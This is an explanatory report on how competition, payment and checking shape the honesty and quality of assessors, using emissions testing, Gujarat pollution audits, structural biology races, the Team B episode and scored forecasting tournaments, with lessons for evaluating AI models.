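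New York is one of the states that use private garages to test car emissions. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 of these garages and found that those with more competitors nearby passed more cars. The state restricts what garages charge for a test, so they can't compete by cutting prices, but they can be lenient. Most also service and repair cars, and Bennett and colleagues estimate that the future business a garage can win by passing a car is worth thousands of dollars a year.

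Passing a car that should fail is illegal but not difficult. A mechanic can make a temporary adjustment that gets the car through, or test a cleaner car in its place. Pierce and Snyder describe inspectors who test a borderline car repeatedly until it seems to pass. Studies from California, Mexico and New York estimate that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail.

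Bennett and colleagues found that competition produced significantly more leniency for the cars whose test results were easiest to manipulate. Since 2004, New York garages have tested cars from model year 1996 onward by reading the car's own computer, while older cars still need an exhaust test that a mechanic can influence. Differences between neighbourhoods, such as richer or more careful owners, are an unlikely explanation, because it is hard to see why they would matter so much more for older cars.

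Garages facing more competition were more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. Garages with loyal customers were less inclined to respond to competition with leniency, while new garages, which still had to build up a clientele, were more lenient than established ones. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by less than the one before.

Bennett and colleagues had no second, independent test of each car, so they inferred leniency from differences in pass rates that the cars' characteristics did not seem to explain. Garages also choose where to open, so the link between local competition and leniency is weaker evidence of causation than the brokerage mergers are.

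### Changing the rules for pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and a false report could cost a firm its certification.

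Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

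1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so a factory could neither choose a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The fee covered the cost of measuring pollution, left a small profit, and did not depend on what the auditor reported.
3. Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about the backchecks, but in the first year the rules named no penalty for inaccuracy.
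4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score an auditor's accuracy, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant the auditor agreed with the backchecks on average. Because a reading that was too high for one pollutant could offset a reading that was too low for another, the score was better at detecting consistent bias than carelessness.

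Under the new rules, auditors no longer competed to please factories, but in the second year they competed on accuracy, because their bonus depended on how they ranked against other auditors.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also backchecked some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit, but 59% were over it in the backchecks. Some 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. A made-up reading in that range makes a factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

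Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backcheck readings.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how firms reported, in addition to any effect it had on attracting honest firms. Backchecks of these firms' errors at both kinds of factory point in the same direction, but the comparison is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

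About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the average difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average.

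The reductions came from the heaviest polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Moderate polluters had little to fear from an accurate report because the board seldom took severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Better information therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

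### Which parts of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the backchecks, because every factory under the new rules got all four together. The sample was too small to test each one on a separate group.

The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling, probably because real pollution was falling. At the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped to 0.26 standard deviations above that trend, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. The bonus is the obvious cause, but it began for the whole group at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes made at the same time. The researchers also used the auditors' first-year readings to show them how the scoring worked, and that feedback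 could have made them more careful even without the money.

The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. When a college had recently backchecked one of an auditor's factories, the auditor reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because the auditor realised that those factories could be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Auditors who expect no checks can keep a higher fee without doing better work. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, which weakens the effect of backchecks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, so a government that copied only one part of the reform could not expect the same results.

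The whole package seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. Two years may also be too short to reveal some problems, such as backcheckers starting to collude with the auditors.

### Why competition helped in some markets and hurt in others

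The table compares the markets where researchers measured the effect of having more competitors. It omits Gujarat because the experiment there changed the rules of competition rather than the number of auditors.

| Market | Who pays the assessor | When errors come to light | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (Becker and Milbourn) | The company that issues the bond | Often many years later | Higher and less informative ratings |
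| Insurance companies (Doherty and colleagues) | Usually the insurer | If an insurer gets into trouble | A stricter second rating and better information |
| Profit forecasts (Hong and Kacperczyk) | Investors, indirectly | Within about a year | Less optimism |
| Car emissions (Bennett and colleagues) | The motorist | Rarely | More cars passed |

Who pays the assessor explains part of the pattern. Motorists and bond issuers want a good result, and their assessors became more generous as competition increased. Investors want to know what a company will earn, and analysts became less biased with more competition. But insurers also want good ratings, and competition seems to have made their ratings more informative. What an assessor can offer to win business from a rival probably matters more. A New York garage could offer motorists an easy pass, while S&P could offer strong insurers a test that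 weaker ones would fail.

Even where the assessed party pays, a few customers may want accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that Gujarati auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more under the old rules, but evidently too few customers wanted accuracy to keep auditors honest across the market.

Fast feedback also seems to help. Investors can check a profit forecast against the real figure within about a year, but an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it is due. An agency can therefore profit from a generous rating long before anyone can show that it was wrong. Becker and Milbourn suggest that differences in payment and feedback explain why competition worked better among stock analysts than among rating agencies.

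Freedom to publish without permission is useful but may not be enough. Companies can't stop an unwelcome analyst from covering them, which is how Whitney's warning reached the market. S&P and Moody's can also publish ratings nobody has paid for, yet the ratings they issued rose as Fitch grew.

The studies don't point to a best number of competitors. Losing an analyst did the most damage where there were five or fewer analysts, while adding garages increased leniency up to the sixth garage. The studies cover only four markets, which differ in many ways besides payment and feedback, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. The evidence from Gujarat is stronger, but it supports a narrower claim that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make the same firms report more honestly.

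A government that pays for its own advice resembles the investors more than the motorists, because it uses the assessment it pays for. Its advisors may still pander to it. The Gujarat reform would not have prevented such pandering if the regulator had wanted to hear that its factories were clean.

Backchecks also require something that a second person can measure again. A second auditor can remeasure a chimney's emissions, and a second tester with the same access could repeat many tests of an AI model. Backchecks would not work for forecasts of how dangerous the next generation of models will be, so anyone who wants to assign AI auditors centrally, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors, would need another way to judge such forecasts.

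## Races to publish first in science

Scientists compete mainly for credit, and most of it is supposed to go to whoever publishes first. The fear of being beaten may make them work harder or publish before the work is ready. Economists who measured both speed and quality in structural biology found that scientists finished the most important projects sooner but did them less well.

### Why structural biology suits the question

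Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of large biological molecules, mostly proteins. They usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the pattern the X-rays make. Two teams studying the same protein are trying to find the same shape, so if one publishes first, the other's paper can lose most of its novelty.

Nearly all of these structures end up in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, because most journals require authors to deposit a structure there before they will publish it. The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data, when it deposited its structure and when the structure became public. A deposit stays secret until the paper comes out, or for a year at most. Researchers can therefore use the dates to find cases in which two teams had finished the same protein before either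 could see the other's result, even if the losing team never published.

The archive also checks each structure with standard software, so the scientists who submit it cannot overstate its quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, combined three of the archive's measures into one score: how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, how well the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside as a test, and how much of the protein chain bends at implausible angles. The score measures how well a team did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

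### A model of speed against quality

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same problem, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, for example by trying to grow a usable crystal. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing. Extra time improves quality, but each month adds less than the one before. The expected reward is:

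potential × quality × expected share of the credit

A project's potential is what it would be worth if the scientist did it perfectly. The scientist's expected share lies between the winner's share and the loser's smaller one, and it falls with every month of extra work because the rival becomes more likely to finish first. A later reward is also worth a little less. The scientist should publish when another month would no longer improve the work enough to make up for these losses.

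The best moment to stop working on a project and publish comes sooner if a rival is more likely to exist, if the winner's share is much larger than the loser's, or if rivals tend to start at about the same time. The project's potential doesn't directly affect this timing, because it multiplies the whole reward, but projects with more potential attract more investment and so more rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects and do them worst.

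### What happened to the most important proteins

To test the prediction, Hill and Stein needed to know how important each project looked beforehand. They estimated how often other scientists would cite the resulting paper in its first three years, using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical procedure to select the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The estimates explain only about 18% of the variation in papers' citation rankings, so they are a rough guide to potential.

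The sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein set aside about a fifth of them, which came from groups with less reason to race. Among the rest, they compared projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th):

- About 10% of the high-potential projects ended in a race between teams that had both deposited a structure before either became public, against about 6% of the low-potential ones.
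- Teams took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, out of a typical 1.8 years. This leaves out the time they spent growing crystals, which the archive does not record.
- Quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain part of the quality gap. Large proteins do get lower scores, but allowing for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins might explain another part. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap shrank to about half a standard deviation, and the difference in time became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

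### Groups with less reason to race

The structures that Hill and Stein had set aside came from structural genomics groups. These are large, mostly publicly funded projects that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and share the results. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less to lose if someone else published first.

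Structural genomics groups and scientists competing for credit produced work of similar quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but much faster among the competing scientists. The structural genomics groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while the competing scientists spent less time on them. If high-potential proteins are harder in ways that size does not capture, that should lower quality equally in both groups, so the difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of competition. By that measure, competition made scientists finish high-potential projects more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of the work by 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect could be larger, because the structural genomics groups may also have cared about publishing first.

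The structural genomics groups were also about a year faster on average, with no loss of quality, largely because they rarely stopped to write papers. Competition for credit therefore did not produce the fastest work overall.

Structures that ended up in a race were hardly any worse than those that did not, which fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to rivals they fear, even if those rivals don't exist, so actual races are a poor measure of pressure. They compared human proteins, which attract more races, with proteins from other organisms. The human ones took about two months less and scored 0.2 standard deviations lower on quality. But if races alone explained that gap, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either fear of rivals varies much more than the number of races does,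 or human proteins differ in some other way.

A survey experiment avoids that problem, though it records only what scientists say they would do. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random half of them that another team was almost certainly working on it. That half expected to finish in 11 months, while those who thought they had no rival expected to take 17. Those told of a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, with a drop of 3.4% on an index of six precautions and of 5% to 10% for the most demanding ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Answers from more than 8,000 scientists, most of them in other fields, showed a similar pattern. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

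### How much the loser forfeits

The pressure to rush depends on how much credit a team loses by finishing second. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein examined 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but deposited its structure a week after the Irvine team did. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a specialist journal and received 39.

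Across all the races, losers received 21% fewer citations than winners, which left them with about 44% of the pair's total. Winning teams were somewhat more likely to come from leading universities, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the result. Most of the penalty came from journal editors, since losers were about 20% less likely to get into a top journal. Among papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only about 4%. The penalty also grew with the delay. A loser whose structure came out within a month of the winner's lost almost nothing, while one eight months behind lost about half.

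Reputation affected citations more than being first did. In races between equally well-regarded teams, the winner got about 55% of the citations. A well-regarded team that beat a lesser-known one got 65%, but a lesser-known team that beat a well-regarded one got only 46%.

Scientists expected losing a race to be much worse than it was. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project when a rival published first in *Science*. The middle column of the table covers the most similar real cases, in which the loser was beaten early and one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

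| | All projects | Most similar cases | Scientists' expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten after finishing | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing if beaten | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost by the loser | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |

The first row overstates the scientists' error if they were also thinking of rivals whose overlap with their work the archive doesn't record. The last row matters most for rushing. Suppose a team has an even chance of winning, and another month of work would reduce that chance to 40%. If the loser forfeits 21% of the credit, the month is worth spending if it makes the paper at least 2.4% more valuable. If the loser forfeits 59%, the improvement has to be at least 9.1%. A team that expects the larger loss would skip many worthwhile improvements.

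Losing early can even lead to broader work. Teams beaten before they had deposited a structure took 1.4 years longer than those beaten afterwards, and they often added more proteins or turned to studying the protein's function.

### Whether the speed is worth the cost

Rushed work does little harm if others can easily build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of a survey of birds' egg proteins that covers half as many species because its author was in a hurry. Another scientist can add the missing species without redoing the rest. But improving a rushed protein structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. If a careful team needs a year and a hurried one six months, a hurried team followed by a careful one takes eighteen months to reach the result the careful team could have reached alone in twelve.

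Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. The first improved version took 3.1 years to appear on average, and the best version took 4.1 years. A scientist who only wanted a general idea of how a protein works could use the rushed structure and so gained a few months. A company designing a drug often needs more detail, and may have had to wait years for it.

Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on repeat work since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. The higher figure counts every repeated structure, whether or not it was better than the first. Both figures assume that racing caused the repeats, although scientists would probably have redone some structures anyway as equipment improved. The estimates also leave out the harm of waiting for good structures and the benefit of getting the first ones sooner. Competition may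 also make scientists work harder, and Hill and Stein do not conclude that science would be better off with less of it.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding races. A team that announced it had crystallised a protein could usually expect others to leave it alone while it finished. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now promise to consider papers whose authors were narrowly beaten to publication. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated competition to publish first in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. In their simulation, rewarding whoever was first led scientists to use smaller samples, and giving more credit to those who came second reduced the harm. Faster journal decisions could make matters worse by making quick, weak studies more rewarding.

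### What carries over to AI assessments

Think tanks and outside evaluators may also race to publish the first assessment of a new AI model or policy. Hill and Stein name three conditions for a field to show the same pattern, and AI meets some more fully than others.

The model of publication races depends on people agreeing in advance about which projects matter. This condition holds at least as well in AI as in science, because everyone can see that a new AI system from a leading company will attract attention. A public release also lets many evaluators start on the same day, and the model predicts more rushing when rivals start together.

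Losing the race must carry a penalty. The biology figures for this penalty do not apply to evaluators, because most of it came through journals, and an evaluator that publishes on its own website needs no editor's approval. The penalty could be larger if officials and reporters read only the first assessment, or negligible if they wait for one from an organisation they trust. Evaluators' beliefs about the penalty may matter more than its true size, and those beliefs could be as mistaken as the biologists' were.

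For a race to lower the quality of advice, extra time must also improve the work. Hands-on tests of a model benefit from more time, but an expert's short policy comment may not. If the developer sets a short testing period, the work can be hasty, but rivalry between evaluators is not the cause.

If all three conditions hold, the assessments of the most important models will be the most rushed. The loss of quality could be much larger or smaller than in biology. Readers of an AI assessment have no equivalent of the archive's quality scores, so a hasty evaluator risks less embarrassment than a hasty biologist. Consultancies depend less on public credit, so they have less reason to race to publish first.

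Repair would also work differently for AI evaluations. An evaluator can add tasks to a short test, much as an ornithologist can add species to a survey, and can rerun an automated test cheaply if it still has access to the model. A later team would have to redo a badly designed trial with human participants from the start, as it would with a poor crystal. Scientists can spend three years improving their account of a protein's structure because the protein does not change, but in that time an AI model would become obsolete and the government would long since have made its decision.

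For the same reason, speed often matters more to a government than to a biologist. A government that wants a careful assessment as well as an early one could use the journals' remedy and commit in advance to considering, or paying for, a second assessment.

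## Competing estimates for US intelligence

A government that wants a second assessment has to decide who should provide it and how to judge it. US intelligence has tried two approaches. In 1976 it gave outside experts with known opinions the secret data its own analysts had and asked them for a rival assessment of Soviet power. From 2011 to 2015 it paid university teams to forecast world events and scored them on accuracy.

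### Who asked for Team B

In the 1970s the CIA and the other intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. An agency that disagreed could record a dissent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, believed these estimates understated the Soviet build-up.

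The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes how the board won approval for a "competitive analysis." Its chairman proposed the analysis to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

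Board members helped choose the outsiders, who formed three "B Teams". Two worked on technical questions, and the third, which most accounts call Team B, worked on Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Its report, now declassified as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers deliberately picked people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

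The team had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates implied. If so, it had to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. The critics themselves set this brief. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes opened the work on 18 August by handing out a letter from a board member, Robert Galvin, that stated its purpose. The members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

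Asking whether someone can make a good case is different from asking what is most likely, because a competent advocate can make a good case for many things that are probably false.

### What Team B concluded

Team B decided that there was a good case. It accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts supposed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they were seeking superiority in order to do it. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

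Team B also said that the official analysts tended to play down the Soviet build-up because of what it would mean for arms control talks and for détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. This was close to an accusation of pandering, though Team B did not allege that anyone had ordered the analysts to do it.

Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in 1969 an aide to the defence secretary objected to a passage in a draft estimate. The passage said that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to gain the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The Director of Central Intelligence deleted it, and the State Department's analysts restored it as a dissent. The official process therefore already included some competition, which in this case preserved a judgement that a powerful client disliked.

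### How the official estimate moved

The press reported that Team B had turned the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees", but the Senate committee called this incorrect. Garthoff, who had worked on earlier estimates, thinks the direct effect was small. The CIA's statements about Soviet aims became more cautious and equivocal, and Team B encouraged the Air Force's analysts, who already held similar views. According to the final text, the Soviet Union was striving for forces that would leave it better placed than the United States if war came. The military agencies thought this too mild and the State Department thought it too alarming, so both dissented.

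The clearest numerical change was in estimates of missile accuracy, which mattered because only an accurate missile can destroy another missile in a hardened silo. Analysts measure accuracy as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American figures with documents from Soviet archives. In 1974 the agencies had put the distance for the newest Soviet missiles at about 470 metres. Team B challenged that figure. The agencies resisted at first, but their estimates after 1976 generally used about 400 metres. The Soviet documents give 650 to 700 metres, so the agencies had already overstated the missiles' accuracy in 1974, and the revision increased the error.

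American analysts made a larger error on the next versions of the missiles, crediting them with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, while the Soviet documents give roughly 350 to 430. Garthoff attributes this error to flight tests in 1977 and 1978 that seemed better than expected, not to Team B. By 1981 an official estimate held that a Soviet strike could destroy 75% to 80% of the American missile silos it targeted. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991.

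The Senate committee judged the two technical B Teams, one of which dealt with missile accuracy, the most successful part of the exercise because they had a genuine exchange of views with the official analysts. The committee was assessing procedure and did not try to decide whose estimates were right, so its praise is not evidence that the exchange made the estimates more accurate.

### Team B's predictions against the record

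The table compares some of Team B's other judgements with the outcomes that Garthoff reports.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile long-range missile | The programme would "continue apace" | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | The Soviet Union could quickly convert it to reach the United States | It converted none |
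| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain nuclear forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. This is a little harsh, because Team B hedged many of its claims. For example, it said that the Soviet Union *could* convert the SS-20, which may have been true even though it never happened. But the hedging also made the report hard to test.

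The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines other than by sound, but American intelligence had not seen a working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. By that reasoning, finding a system and failing to find one would both have been signs of danger. No outcome could have disproved Team B's firmest conclusion, which was that the probability of Soviet success was "not zero".

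Soviet aims are harder to check than bomber numbers. Team B argued that insecurity played a much smaller part in Soviet thinking than Americans supposed. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that virtually all of the officials interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Former officials have reasons to describe their own side as defensive, and Podvig argues that such testimony needs support from documents. The documents he found indicate that Soviet leaders chose protected silos so that their missiles could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Garthoff thinks the question can never be fully settled, but knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war.

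### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders could point to official estimates that had been much too low. In 1966 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, but it had 1,601. New evidence had also shown that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was twice what American analysts had thought. The agencies had earlier overestimated Soviet forces, predicting in December 1957 that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four.

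Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in the committee's report that choosing critics made sense because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong. He wrote that someone holding a similar exercise in 1962 might have picked people who had doubted the "missile gap". He also thought outsiders could force a committee to face weaknesses in arguments it had grown comfortable with. Senator Gary Hart replied that the exercise was little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

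Senator Malcolm Wallop, another defender, complained that the committee could not judge the quality of rival estimates without asking which was accurate. He was right, but the evidence that has emerged since mostly counts against Team B.

Models of competing advocates rely on each side having an advocate. Team B argued for one side, but its opponents were a mixed group of civilian and military analysts with a wide range of views, rather than advocates for the other side. The agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known authorities. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C" instead of a hard-line Team B. Team B existed to correct underestimates, so it was of little help when the official projections soon became overestimates. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official projection of Soviet warheads turned out to be too high.

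### A tournament with scores

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, five university-led teams competed to draw the best forecasts from large, scattered crowds of volunteers. The questions ranged from events in the East China Sea to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Each question had to have an answer that would be clear by a known date.

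IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version is:

(probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a president will leave office by December, and another gives 60%. If the president leaves, the forecasters score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the president stays, they score 0.64 and 0.36. The more confident forecaster scores better when right and worse when wrong. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

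The score also discourages pandering. Suppose an advisor believes the chance is 70% but knows the client thinks it is 50%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Agreeing with the client worsens it to 0.25, as does exaggerating to 90%, so the advisor does best by reporting what they believe. The incentive to be honest is weaker if only first place counts, because a team that is behind may gamble on extreme forecasts, but such gambles are less likely to succeed over many questions.

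The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The method beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's own account, which gives the margin over the control group as 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. According to the same account, the project also did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market of professional analysts who had access to classified information.

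After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. Most of the teams had struggled to recruit and keep enough volunteers, so part of the Good Judgment Project's winning margin may have come from having a larger or more committed crowd. The project also randomly assigned its own forecasters to different working conditions, which gave better evidence about methods than the contest between universities could. For example, forecasts from teams did about 10% better than the combined forecasts of people working alone.

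Team B's members were chosen for their opinions, and the exercise did not reward them for being right. The board that commissioned Team B also had a view about the right answer. In its tournament, IARPA judged its teams' forecasts against actual events. Those teams could hold any opinion, but they lost their funding if another team forecast better.

A forecasting tournament could have tested parts of the 1976 dispute, such as how many Backfire bombers the Soviet Union would build. The main question was what Soviet leaders wanted, which a tournament could not have scored because no event on a known date would have settled it. Even the Backfire forecast took eight years to check, and by then the United States had begun a large military build-up of its own.

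### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Researchers have since scored forecasts about AI. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and biology, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they answered 59 questions, first alone and then in online groups, and typically spent dozens of hours on them.

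By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Three of the questions asked how well AI models would do by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI models achieved. Well-calibrated forecasters would, on average, give about 50% to a result at least as good as the real one. The experts' average was 30%, which suggests that they expected slower progress than occurred, though three related tests are too few to show how large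 the bias was.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. A good record of forecasting world politics evidently does not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI, so a government would need forecasters' scores from the field it wants advice on.

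Later forecasts over a shorter period did better. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This doesn't prove that forecasters have improved, because different people answered and they were predicting only a year ahead.

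AI models now compete with human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters' scores came from a single round in 2024, so the models were being compared with an old result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its objection. Unlike the argument between Team B and the CIA, this one could be settled by a new round in which models and superforecasters answer the same questions.

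### Why scores say little about rare disasters

The 2022 tournament was mainly about catastrophes, but its scores so far are of little use for judging those forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially about the risk of a biological catastrophe. The two groups were equally accurate on near-term questions, so their scores do not show which group is right about that risk.

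Suppose an advisor believes that a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year, but tells a sceptical client that the chance is 0.1%. In a year without the disaster, an honest forecast would have scored 0.0009 and the false one scores 0.000001, where lower is better, so the false forecast looks slightly better in 97 years out of 100. The honest forecast would still score better over many years, but the advisor who shades it can expect to lose only about 0.0008 points a year. The advisor who shaded 70% to 50% in the earlier example expected to lose 0.04, nearly fifty times as much. Even if the chance really is 3% a year, the client would have to wait about 23 years for an even chance of seeing the disaster.

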